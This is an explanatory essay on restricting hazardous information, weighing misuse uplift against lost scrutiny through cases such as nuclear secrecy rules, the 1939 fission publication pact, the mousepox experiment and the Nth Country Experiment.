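# Restricting hazardous information: the misuse it prevents and the scrutiny it costs

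## What is weighed when dangerous knowledge is withheld

Restricting hazardous information means limiting who may see knowledge that could help somebody do serious harm. Governments restrict the design of nuclear weapons, biologists have restricted details of toxins and viruses, and AI companies restrict some of their models. Restriction includes an official classifying a document, an editor cutting a paragraph, a scientist deciding not to publish, or an institution opening its files only to selected people. Restrictions can keep knowledge from people who would misuse it, but they also keep it from outside experts who might have found a mistake in it, a danger in how its owners handle it, or a defence against it.

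The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *information hazard* in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Suppose a university laboratory is testing a cattle vaccine and finds that one alteration to the virus lets it infect vaccinated animals. The laboratory has kept the altered virus and drafted a paper. It can publish the paper in full, redact it by reporting the finding without the alteration, or not publish it at all.

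Withholding a paper affects only the *marginal* danger and benefit, meaning the difference between the world with the restriction and the world without it. The total harm a deliberate outbreak could do and the total good that veterinary science does are both enormous, but the laboratory controls neither. Most of the danger would exist even if nobody had run the experiment, because the virus circulates in the wild, earlier papers describe its relatives, and a competent hostile team might find the alteration by itself. Losing one paper would also leave most of the benefit of veterinary science intact.

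As an invented example, a hostile group might have a 5 in 1,000 chance of causing an outbreak if the draft is never published, and a 6 in 1,000 chance if the paper is published in full. The *misuse uplift*, the increase in an actor's chance of causing deliberate harm that comes from having the information, is the difference of 1 in 1,000, not the full 6 in 1,000. This uplift is multiplied by the severity of the harm, so a small uplift towards a catastrophe can outweigh a large one towards a nuisance. If the group would almost certainly have learned of the alteration anyway (if its *counterfactual availability* was high), the uplift is small however severe the outbreak would be.

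The same reasoning applies to the *loss of scrutiny*, which is the fall in the chance that someone finds a flaw, a false claim or a missing safeguard. *Independent scrutiny* is examination by competent people who do not answer to the organisation that holds the information. Suppose the laboratory's result is wrong because a batch of vaccine was spoiled. Other laboratories might have an 80% chance of discovering this from the full paper and a 50% chance from the redacted one. If the paper is never released, only the group's own staff will examine it, and the chance might be 20%. The loss of scrutiny is then 30 percentage points for redacting the paper and 60 for withholding it entirely. Comparing these losses with the uplift requires a common unit, and therefore an estimate of the damage on each side.

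Calling something an information hazard therefore does little to settle whether it should be withheld. Bostrom said explicitly that he was cataloguing the harms of information, not weighing them against its benefits. His definition also covers only *true* information. In the cattle case, nobody yet knows whether the finding is true, and a restriction would shut out the people best placed to find out.

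### Dual use

Withholding dangerous knowledge reduces scrutiny of it, and that loss matters because the knowledge usually has other uses. In US export law, "dual-use" technology has both civil and military applications, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). Biologists use the term more broadly, for knowledge that can serve good or bad ends. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out that knowledge of potentially pandemic pathogens helps both people developing countermeasures and anyone who wants to use disease as a weapon. Even an innocent discovery about how a common drug works could help someone adapt a pathogen to resist it, while an alarming discovery may do good by warning people of a danger. They conclude that no "bright lines" separate a blacklist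 of purely harmful biological information from everything else.

The US Congress had the same difficulty with physics. Senator McMahon's atomic energy bill of December 1945 would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". According to Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, legislators could not find a workable line between the two, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 strictly controlled nearly all the information in both categories.

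### The forms a restriction can take

People who hold hazardous information can restrict it themselves by redacting it or not publishing it, and they may do so under some pressure. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of American nuclear work, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. Quist records that the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. Holders can also use managed access, which means releasing information only to vetted people on stated conditions.

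Governments have stronger tools. Under ordinary classification, information becomes a national security secret only when an official decides that it meets the definition. Export controls restrict transfers, so an American university may need a licence before it shares certain technology with a foreign national, even in conversation or training. Governments can also control unclassified information. In 1980 Congress let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protect details of the security measures at commercial nuclear plants. Legislators debated how likely it had to be that a disclosure would have a significant adverse effect. They rejected "could have", which would have let the Commission withhold almost anything, and "is likely to", which would have required better than even odds. They settled on "could reasonably be expected to".

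The most sweeping American rule concerns nuclear weapons. The 1946 Act created a category called Restricted Data. The current definition, given in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. On the usual reading, such information is "born secret", or "born classified", meaning that no official has to act to classify it. Quist explains that it enters the category as soon as it originates, even if a private citizen with no government contract thought of it. A physicist who worked out a piece of Restricted Data at her own desk could find that the law forbade her to communicate it to anyone without authorisation, and perhaps even to keep it.

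The rule's reach is less certain than the slogan suggests. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes only that the Act "was open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret. The current regulations, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are categories derived from it), leave much to an official's judgment. The official must consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would make the system look foolish, whether it would significantly assist an adversary or help terrorists, and whether publication would benefit the public. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must not classify the information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, in writing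 and with a public notice. This power was first used in 2001, for a laser process that separates isotopes. Quist, commenting on an earlier version of the regulations, doubted that they fit the Act, because an official can only choose whether to release information that the Act has already made secret.

For most other science, American policy starts from the opposite presumption. On 21 September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It established the policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research here means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Where national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the mechanism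 is classification, and the funding agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant.

The directive rested partly on the argument that closing off universities and open scientific communication would do science much harm while barely hindering the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson had concluded in 1982 that a good deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union by many routes, of which these were a minor one. The White House added that leakage through universities might well grow as they worked more closely with industry. It also left an exception for restrictions that other statutes impose. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the directive, criticized it for containing what a careful reading revealed to be a "loophole" for renewed control.

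Information covered by the born-secret rule is restricted until an official releases it, while NSDD-189 leaves information open unless an official restricts it. The default matters for scrutiny because officials never closely examine most information, so it tends to keep the status it started with.

NSDD-189 is still in force, though under strain. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), found that its principles still largely govern federal research. A body of "research security" rules on disclosure, training and foreign ties has grown up alongside it. These rules mainly govern researchers' relationships, not what they may publish. In early 2026, Mayer Brown notes, the Pentagon announced stronger security measures for the fundamental research it funds. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*,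 reported on 4 December that the National Science Foundation had dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants but still faced calls to revise its research security policies. Rules about collaborators leave published papers open to every reader, but they can still reduce the number of people who know the work well enough to criticise it.

### What reviewers examine

People who say that secrecy prevents scrutiny may mean scrutiny of any of three things. The first is the hazardous finding, where reviewers can check whether the altered virus really infects vaccinated cattle and what would stop it. The second is the safety of the programme that holds the finding, which in the cattle case means the freezer, staff training and the accident record. The third is the decision to restrict, since the laboratory may have hidden its draft because the result was dangerous or because it embarrassed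 the company that makes the vaccine.

A restriction need not damage all of these equally. An inspector can check whether the freezer locks without knowing the alteration, but anyone repeating the experiment needs to know it. The nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations allow for this difference. They presume that information relating solely to health, safety or the environment is unclassified, and they forbid officials to use classification to delay its release. The word "solely" limits these protections, since an accident report may also reveal something about a weapon.

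A current example of review aimed at the programme comes from biology. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, proposed in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to strengthen the committees through which research institutions oversee the safety of their own laboratories. The draft would also require public incident reports that identify the researchers involved. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, expected resistance to that provision and warned that fear of harassment could lead researchers not to report incidents at all, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026). Making the reports public could therefore leave reviewers with less information.

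The decision to restrict is the hardest of the three to check from outside. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids officials from classifying nuclear information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. People with access who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. They have a right to appeal and are protected from retaliation. Members of the public may also propose declassification, but they must describe the information, which is difficult if they have never seen it.

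### The people on each side

Possible misusers differ greatly in their resources. A *state* may have its own scientists, money and intelligence service, and it counts as a *determined state adversary* once it has decided to acquire a capability. An *organised group* has some people and funds but usually no weapons laboratory. A *lone individual* has only what he can learn and buy. What each can do with a secret depends on the secret. Lewis and colleagues observe that only large, state-like actors could build a nuclear weapon even with perfect knowledge, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Withholding matters most against a *middle-capability actor*, who could use the knowledge but would be unlikely to discover it alone.

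Withholding information also affects who can review it. An *insider reviewer*, such as a colleague in the laboratory or an official with a security clearance, already has access. An *outside reviewer* depends on what the holder releases. Access is distinct from independence, though the two are often linked in practice. A colleague who can see everything may owe his job to the head of the laboratory, while a scientist from another institution, if the laboratory lets her in, can have the same access without owing it anything.

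### Why "openness against secrecy" is too coarse

Lewis and colleagues argue against the common framing of these cases as a contest between openness, which brings faster science and freer speech, and secrecy, which protects against harm. Most biological knowledge is dual use and builds in small steps on what is already public, so little of it clearly calls for full openness or full secrecy. The right degree of openness also depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably already know an easily discovered fact, so sharing it mainly helps defenders, but if they are many and unskilled, most of them might never discover it on their own.

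Openness and secrecy can also both backfire. Lewis and his co-authors cite the Geneva protocols, in which Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons and so revealed to Japan that they thought such weapons useful. Japan went on to develop its own. If the cattle laboratory keeps its work secret, another group may make the same alteration in good faith, without knowing that it needs better containment.

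A single scale from secret to open also can't show that one option may be better than another for both scrutiny and preventing misuse. In the cattle case, the laboratory could send the complete result to six vaccine laboratories and the national veterinary service, and publish nothing. This would be more secret than publishing a redacted paper that anyone can read. Yet it might well produce better scrutiny, because the recipients could repeat the experiment, and give less help to anyone planning misuse, because no stranger would learn that there was anything to look for. Lewis and colleagues therefore ask which form of disclosure most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, and they want more options between full publication and silence.

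Coarse rules still have advantages. Under a directive that makes research either classified or free, scientists can know before they begin whether their work is restricted, and an official who wants a result kept quiet has to classify it openly or leave it alone. Finer gradations give officials more discretion, which they can use to hide a bad motive as easily as to fit a hard case. Lewis and colleagues themselves accept that regulated activities need clear boundaries, but warn that some hazardous work will fall outside them.

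## Kinds of hazardous information and what withholding can achieve for each

What a restriction can achieve depends on what kind of information is dangerous. An editor can cut a gene sequence from a paper much more easily than the fact that the experiment worked, since that result is usually what the paper is about.

Bostrom lists six modes by which hazardous information travels. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Demonstrating that something is possible can also make others more likely to try it and to succeed. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent fact or idea, even one already in print. A *template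 hazard* comes from presenting a model that others imitate, such as a bad role model. A *signalling hazard* comes from what people's words or actions reveal about them. An *evocation hazard* comes from how something is expressed, since a vivid description can evoke mental states that a dry account of the same event would not.

Data, ideas and attention matter most for deliberate misuse, because they affect what an attacker can do and which method he chooses. Templates and evocation are more likely to affect whether he wants to attack, which is rarely the concern with a technical paper. Signalling can reduce scrutiny even without any restriction. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and the subject then loses its best critics.

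Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. An *enemy hazard* is the risk that an enemy, or a potential one, becomes stronger by obtaining information. It can arise through several of the modes, as when spies copy a blueprint or a rival army watches a new tactic succeed. A country's own military research can therefore endanger it by producing things worth stealing. Bostrom suggests that secrecy may not be able to protect a lead of more than about one generation of weapons. If so, a country already far ahead gains little by inventing faster and may only speed up both sides, so its best protection might be not to do the research.

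### What a restriction can do

Data are the easiest kind of information to withhold, because an author can remove them without changing the rest of the paper. The protection lasts until an attacker reproduces them. Anyone checking the finding can still judge the paper's reasoning and experimental controls, but must take the missing data on trust unless given access to them or to the materials needed to produce new data.

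An idea may fit into one sentence, and people who have heard it can't be made to forget it. Restricting an idea therefore works only before it has spread, and only against people unlikely to think of it themselves. After it has spread, the holder can still withhold the details that make it work, which means treating them as data. Reviewers have to hear the idea to judge it, so each one might pass it on, but they may need little other information. For example, a competent physicist who learns that someone has proposed a fission bomb can start doing the calculations himself.

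With an attention hazard, the information is already public. An attacker has many ways to do harm, and anyone who points out the most potent ones shortens the search. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A holder can only limit how much they draw attention to the information. Lewis and colleagues mention leaving a possible misuse unstated where specialists could infer it, or writing in jargon that only professionals easily follow. They warn that these measures have drawbacks and may stop working as the scientific literature becomes more accessible.

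Clumsy suppression can create the attention it was meant to avoid. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and his co-authors add that a public row over whether a paper should have appeared draws attention to the paper and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear most. Claims about which dangers deserve priority are also hard to scrutinize. Anyone can check a published fact, but to check these claims a reviewer needs to see how the dangers compare, which is the information an attacker would most like to have.

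### Judging a particular piece

Besides asking what a piece of information adds to what is already widely available, Lewis and his co-authors offer several tests of how dangerous it is. Many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge, and each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are still unknown. The piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. It could be a technique with broad applications, or *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, rather than an experimental result. A censor who focuses on alarming results may therefore miss a dull methods paper that would help an attacker more.

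Information can also substitute for other resources. A simpler procedure might let an attacker do without an expensive machine or an experienced colleague. That would help a small group that has neither far more than a state that has both.

The hazard can also change with time. A published genome is little help to someone who can't build the organism from it, but it becomes more useful as the technology for doing so gets cheaper. Lewis and his colleagues therefore recommend judging information by its likely future hazard as well as its present one. Wrongly withholding information is easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because a laboratory can't take back what it has published.

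They also say that uncertainty is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard tends to do more harm than overestimating it. They add that information that clarifies the degree of hazard is very valuable. These two points can conflict, since outsiders may need to see a result to find out how dangerous it is.

### Secrets about targets and enemies

Governments also hold hazardous information that has little to do with laboratories. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) divides the information a government may want to hide from terrorists into three classes.

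*Organisational information* helps a government predict how terrorists operate, but could also help terrorists find weaknesses in their own organisations. The US Defense Department's Harmony database holds more than a million documents captured in Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere. The government declassified many of them, and researchers used these to identify vulnerabilities common to covert organisations. Shapiro and Siegel would release such material whenever society can make better use of it than terrorists can. They expect that it usually can, because many independent analysts can work on the material, while the terrorist groups they have in mind rely on a few writers.

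*General information* serves science, good government or corporate accountability, but someone can analyse it to discover unknown vulnerabilities. In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student, used public information to map the American fibre-optic network and identified its choke points. A terrorist would presumably have wanted the map, but Gorman's analysis also pointed to cost-effective ways of making the network less fragile. Because the danger came from combining the information, a restriction would have had to cover many individually harmless records, and it would also have prevented Gorman's analysis.

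*Target-specific information* reveals a vulnerability that somebody already knows about. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of a series of reports by Congress's auditors on weak defences at commercial nuclear plants. The reports helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. The hazard ends when the operator repairs the weakness, whereas an idea stays dangerous for as long as people can use it. Telling only the government may not get the weakness repaired. In a report that Shapiro and Siegel cite, congressional researchers found that protecting firms from liability makes them disclose more weaknesses to officials but also makes them less likely to fix those weaknesses.

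Officials have tended to examine the danger of releasing information more carefully than the benefit. Shapiro and Siegel describe an otherwise excellent study of public mapping data by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It gave officials clear yes-or-no questions for assessing the data's value to attackers, but none for assessing their value to everyone else. Of the 186 homeland security officials whom Shapiro and Siegel surveyed, 67% said the use of "sensitive but unclassified" labels had increased since 2000, and only five people said it had decreased.

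### The silence on fission

In 1939 and 1940 physicists tried to withhold first an idea and then data, and were much more successful with the data. The historian Spencer Weart follows the attempt in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) through the papers of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist. Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that strikes a nucleus releases more neutrons to strike others. When news that uranium could split reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He doubted that a chain reaction would occur.

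By March both men had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he accepted the majority view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. (Bostrom similarly suggests that the best reason for uncompromising openness may be the risk that exceptions would erode fragile norms of truth-seeking.) Szilard and his friends proposed that laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchange manuscripts privately and delay printing them, and they won over leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington.

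Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and a mistaken press report had led them to think that Americans had announced it first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and officially supported research began in both countries.

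Weart thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success", but the pact could probably have gained only some delay. The discovery of fission was already public. Physicists in several countries were also pursuing the same lines of research, as the historian David Holloway points out in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

Withholding data, by contrast, may have hindered German reactor research. In 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs so few that it could be used to slow neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the measurement secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later made the same measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they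 never obtained enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

If so, secrecy worked by denying Germany scrutiny of its own work, since a published American figure could have exposed the mistake. It denied British scientists the same check. Following French colleagues who had fled to England, they also thought carbon an unlikely choice. How much the secret hindered Germany is uncertain. Holloway mentions other explanations for the German failure, including a divided scientific community and Werner Heisenberg's poor grasp of how much material a bomb would need.

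In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which withheld the sensitive ones and approved others as harmless. By then Louis Turner of Princeton had agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But in June the *Physical Review* published an experiment by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson demonstrating the first step in making it. Weart says they had not seen the connection with fission. Their data were most dangerous if the reader already had Turner's idea.

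The absence of publications then became a clue in itself. According to a review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, the physicist Georgy Flyorov was already urging colleagues and officials to restart Soviet nuclear research when he noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on the subject. He correctly inferred that there was a secret project, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Igor Golovin, another Soviet physicist, similarly recalled that the lack of any American response to a discovery by Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb, according to a passage that the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes by way of a book by Herbert York. In Bostrom's terms this is a signalling hazard, since the missing papers showed how seriously Americans took the physics without revealing any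 of it.

That signal had some value, because Soviet officials already had the idea but lacked confidence in it. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) had already urged military use of atomic energy, relying mostly on papers published abroad. According to an editorial note in the Wilson Center's digital archive, leading Soviet scientists thought a related proposal impractical, and the government decided against a military programme that year. Soviet researchers had also learned of the American and German programmes from a *New York Times* article in 1940, according to a summary of Holloway's work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

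The episode is good evidence that an expert can notice a sudden silence, but poor evidence that noticing it led the Soviet Union to start its project. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the German advance preoccupied the government and that Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a feasibility project on 28 September 1942, after separate intelligence about German work arrived. The review of Holloway's book leaves open whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself.

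### Mousepox and the predictable result

The cattle vaccine experiment imagined earlier resembles a real one. Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations, gave the mousepox virus a gene that affects the immune system. The altered virus killed mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, people asked whether a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. The *Journal of Virology* published the result in February 2001.

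Lewis and his colleagues report that two other researchers from the same institution argued that the outcome was predictable and that the experiment should never have taken place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mousepox Case Study* offers some support for the first claim. According to the study, Jackson and Ramshaw had told the two committees reviewing their proposal that a lethal virus might result. They thought this unlikely because the mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant to mousepox. Neither committee raised any concern beyond routine containment. Jackson also pointed to four earlier papers on poxviruses carrying the same gene.

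If a specialist could have predicted the result, withholding it would have done little to stop a state with good virologists. But Jackson and Ramshaw were specialists, and they had considered the possibility and expected it not to happen. Publication turned a conjecture they had doubted into a demonstrated fact. That would help anyone who had to choose among many conjectures, though it would help a moderately capable actor more than a state able to test them all.

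Lewis and his co-authors regard the finding as a large part of what a motivated attacker would need, and the worst case, a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, as a threat to civilisation. The hazard looks somewhat smaller under their own test, which considers the hardest part an attacker still lacks. Smallpox no longer circulates, so an attacker would also have to obtain or make the virus, which may well have been harder than learning about the gene. That barrier weakens as it becomes easier to build viruses from their published genomes.

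Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two leading smallpox experts, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who saw no reason to suppress the work. The Australian government did not object either, because it found no violation of the treaty banning biological weapons. That was a narrow test, since even entirely peaceful research can help an attacker. Some experts gave better arguments for publishing, saying that the paper had shown a vaccine alone would not be enough and had prompted efforts to develop drugs against smallpox.

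The researchers could have warned vaccine planners that the vaccine had failed without naming the gene. But specialists who knew the four earlier papers might well have guessed it, and drug developers would have needed it to test treatments against the altered virus. Leaving out the gene would have worked best against readers outside the field, most of whom heard about the experiment from the press. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ramshaw mentioned the forthcoming paper to *New Scientist* during an interview on another subject, and the magazine timed an article to coincide with the paper. Jackson thought the article sensationalised the link to weapons. A spokesman for Porton Down, Britain's biodefence laboratory, said it was important to make scientists aware of what their discoveries could do, but that this inevitably risked alerting "the unscrupulous" too. Less publicity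 would have reduced that risk without hiding anything from virologists.

### When the warning carries the idea

Lewis and his co-authors report that public concern prompted two weapons programmes. They say Japan's began in reaction to the Geneva protocols, and al-Qaeda's bioterror programme began because of American concern about bioterrorism. They give each case half a sentence, citing a historical survey for Japan and a *New Yorker* article for al-Qaeda, and do not discuss whether either programme would have begun anyway. These cases make it plausible that alarm can draw an attacker's attention to a weapon, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

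Sometimes warning people about a dangerous idea means spreading it. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* warned against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in ordinary life and might therefore escape immune defences. They wanted to stop the research before anyone completed it, so they had to tell laboratories what to avoid. They also released a long technical report so that other scientists could examine and challenge their reasoning. A vaguer statement would have told attackers less but given critics nothing to check. The timing also favoured openness. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so an attacker could do little with the idea in the meantime, while laboratories and funders could still change their plans.

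## Whether the knowledge would have been obtained anyway

The chance that an attacker would have obtained a piece of knowledge anyway rises over time. Suppose the cattle laboratory withholds its finding, and a hostile group has a 20% chance each year of learning the alteration some other way. The chance that the group has learned it is then 20% after one year, 67% after five and 89% after ten. If the laboratory publishes, the group can learn it at once. Withholding therefore makes a large difference in the first year and little by the tenth, and it delays the group by about five years on average.

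The value of that delay depends on what happens in the meantime. If vaccine makers need three years to produce a vaccine against the altered virus, there is about an even chance that the group will still lack the alteration when the vaccine arrives, after which the secret hardly matters. If nobody is working on a vaccine, the same delay only postpones the danger, and secrecy may be the reason nobody is working on one. Delay is also worth nothing when something else is delaying the attacker anyway. A group that needs six years to build a laboratory loses no time if it can find the alteration during construction.

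### Three routes to the same knowledge

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists three ways an attacker can get knowledge that its discoverer never released. The attacker can discover it independently, get it from another attacker, or learn it from another researcher's publication. Independent discovery depends on how much of the relevant expertise and equipment lies outside the community that made the original discovery.

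Independent discovery is more dangerous when hostile groups share what they find. If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of discovering a piece of hazardous information in a given year, sharing all their results raises each group's chance of having it by the end of the year to about 40%. Groups can also obtain the information through theft or the holder's own mistakes, which can matter as much.

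Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a fair estimate of whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway covers attackers of all abilities. People who argue that they would have tend to have the most capable attackers in mind. In the debate over AI text generators, for example, some people pointed out that governments running disinformation campaigns might employ researchers able to do the work themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this may be true, but reply that many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. Publication makes the most difference to those with moderate capability, who fall in what they call a "Goldilocks zone".

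Which attackers a publication helps depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, publishing it helps even very strong attackers. If a piece of attack software runs at the press of a key, publishing it helps people with almost no skill. One AI paper may come with an insight, the computer code and a trained model. The insight is most useful to a strong group that had narrowly missed it, the code to weaker groups, and the model to people who can't afford to train their own. The question of whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway therefore needs a separate answer for each part of a release.

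Defenders may also get the knowledge without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers, may be the most likely of all to discover an insight on its own. In that case, publishing the insight adds little to the company's defences, though it may still help smaller defenders.

### "Someone else will publish soon"

Researchers who want to publish sometimes say that another group is about to release the same result. Suppose five laboratories have all found the cattle virus alteration. Publication would do 100 units of expected harm through misuse and 30 units of good through scrutiny and better vaccines, a net loss of 70. Each laboratory thinks each of the others has an even chance of publishing. The chance that at least one of the other four will publish is 94%, so a laboratory that stays silent prevents only 6% of the net loss, or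 about 4 units.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it reduces the benefits of publication by as much as the harms, because a rival's paper would bring the scrutiny as well as the danger. It therefore can't by itself turn a harmful publication into a beneficial one. A laboratory may still favor publishing because of what it gains only by being first. If the credit is worth 5 units to it, publishing comes out ahead by 5 to 4. But all five laboratories can reason this way, and if they do, the paper is certain to appear and the world loses 70 units while one laboratory gains 5.

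Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and disregard the chance that a rival will publish. In the example, the answer is that every laboratory should withhold. Even if each has only a 90% chance of withholding, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one publishes, the expected net loss falls from 70 units to 29.

Their rule asks a laboratory to choose a policy for the whole field, but the laboratory controls only itself. Suppose one of five laboratories has announced that it will publish in six months whatever happens. If the other four follow the rule, they delay publication by only six months. Szilard's pact faced this problem with Joliot's team in Paris. A laboratory with no influence over the fifth is correct to predict that someone else will publish, and if it ignores this, it will overestimate what silence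 achieves.

Shevlane and Dafoe's question suits journals, funders and prominent laboratories, because others will follow their decisions. It also suits laboratories that all reason alike, since each one's forecast then depends on the others making the same forecast. A laboratory with a rival should first try to persuade the rival to withhold the information too. If the rival can't be persuaded, the laboratory should count only the delay as a benefit of withholding it.

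Excluding the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature is harder to justify, because no policy can withdraw what is already in print. Still, a field could reach a dangerous capability through twenty papers that each added little to the last, and researchers who judged each paper separately would never see a reason to stop. The remedy is to judge future papers as a series while still counting the old ones as public.

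### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran an experiment to see whether "a few capable physicists" could design a credible nuclear explosive from unclassified material (Frank, 1967, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*). The explosive had to be powerful enough that a few such weapons would make a real difference to a small nation's foreign relations. Analysts were worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever states would build the bomb next, and President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

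David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. Pipkorn left the following year. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, in branches of physics far from bomb design. Selden had studied liquid helium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes his later description of their method: "You just go to the library and you start looking under all the subjects."

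They did this inside a laboratory full of people who knew the answer. They needed security clearances because of the born-secret rule, but had to avoid classified documents. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes how the laboratory isolated the designers. All exchanges with the overseeing committee were in writing, so that no one's reaction could reveal to the designers that they were on the right track. Laboratory staff acted as the imaginary country's support groups, supplying calculations and experimental results that relied only on open techniques. They answered the designers' questions but volunteered nothing, even when they could see the designers making a mistake. The designers recorded every possible leak, including an odd paperweight on a colleague's desk.

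The work took about three man-years over two and a half years, and almost half of that went on the final report and other documentation. The designers submitted their work in December 1966. They had chosen the harder of the two bomb types used in 1945, partly because the problem appealed to them more, and they said they could have finished the easier type much sooner. Eby and Germain, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

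Livermore ran a hypothetical test of the design in April 1967, but whether the bomb would have worked is still partly secret. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argued that there was no evidence of success. Censors had removed almost everything relevant from the 1967 report, and in one surviving passage Eby and Germain called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". However, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein thought this comparison was too vague to settle much.

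The evidence has improved since then. In the 1969 report, which the National Security Archive (2025) has posted, Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded and that its success was unclassified. A State Department notice from the time also refers to a "workable nuclear weapons design". Livermore evidently did believe the design would work. Wellerstein's other objection, that designing a bomb on paper is far from building one, still holds. Under the experiment's rules, the designers were to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so they did not have to solve the problems of manufacture and supply.

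The designers also saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive", or hydrogen bomb, "without testing", though they added that further study might change their minds. According to an appendix on costs, the largest expense would be producing the plutonium. A suitable plant would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. Keeping bomb designs secret would delay a country little or not at all if it could design its bomb while the plant was being built.

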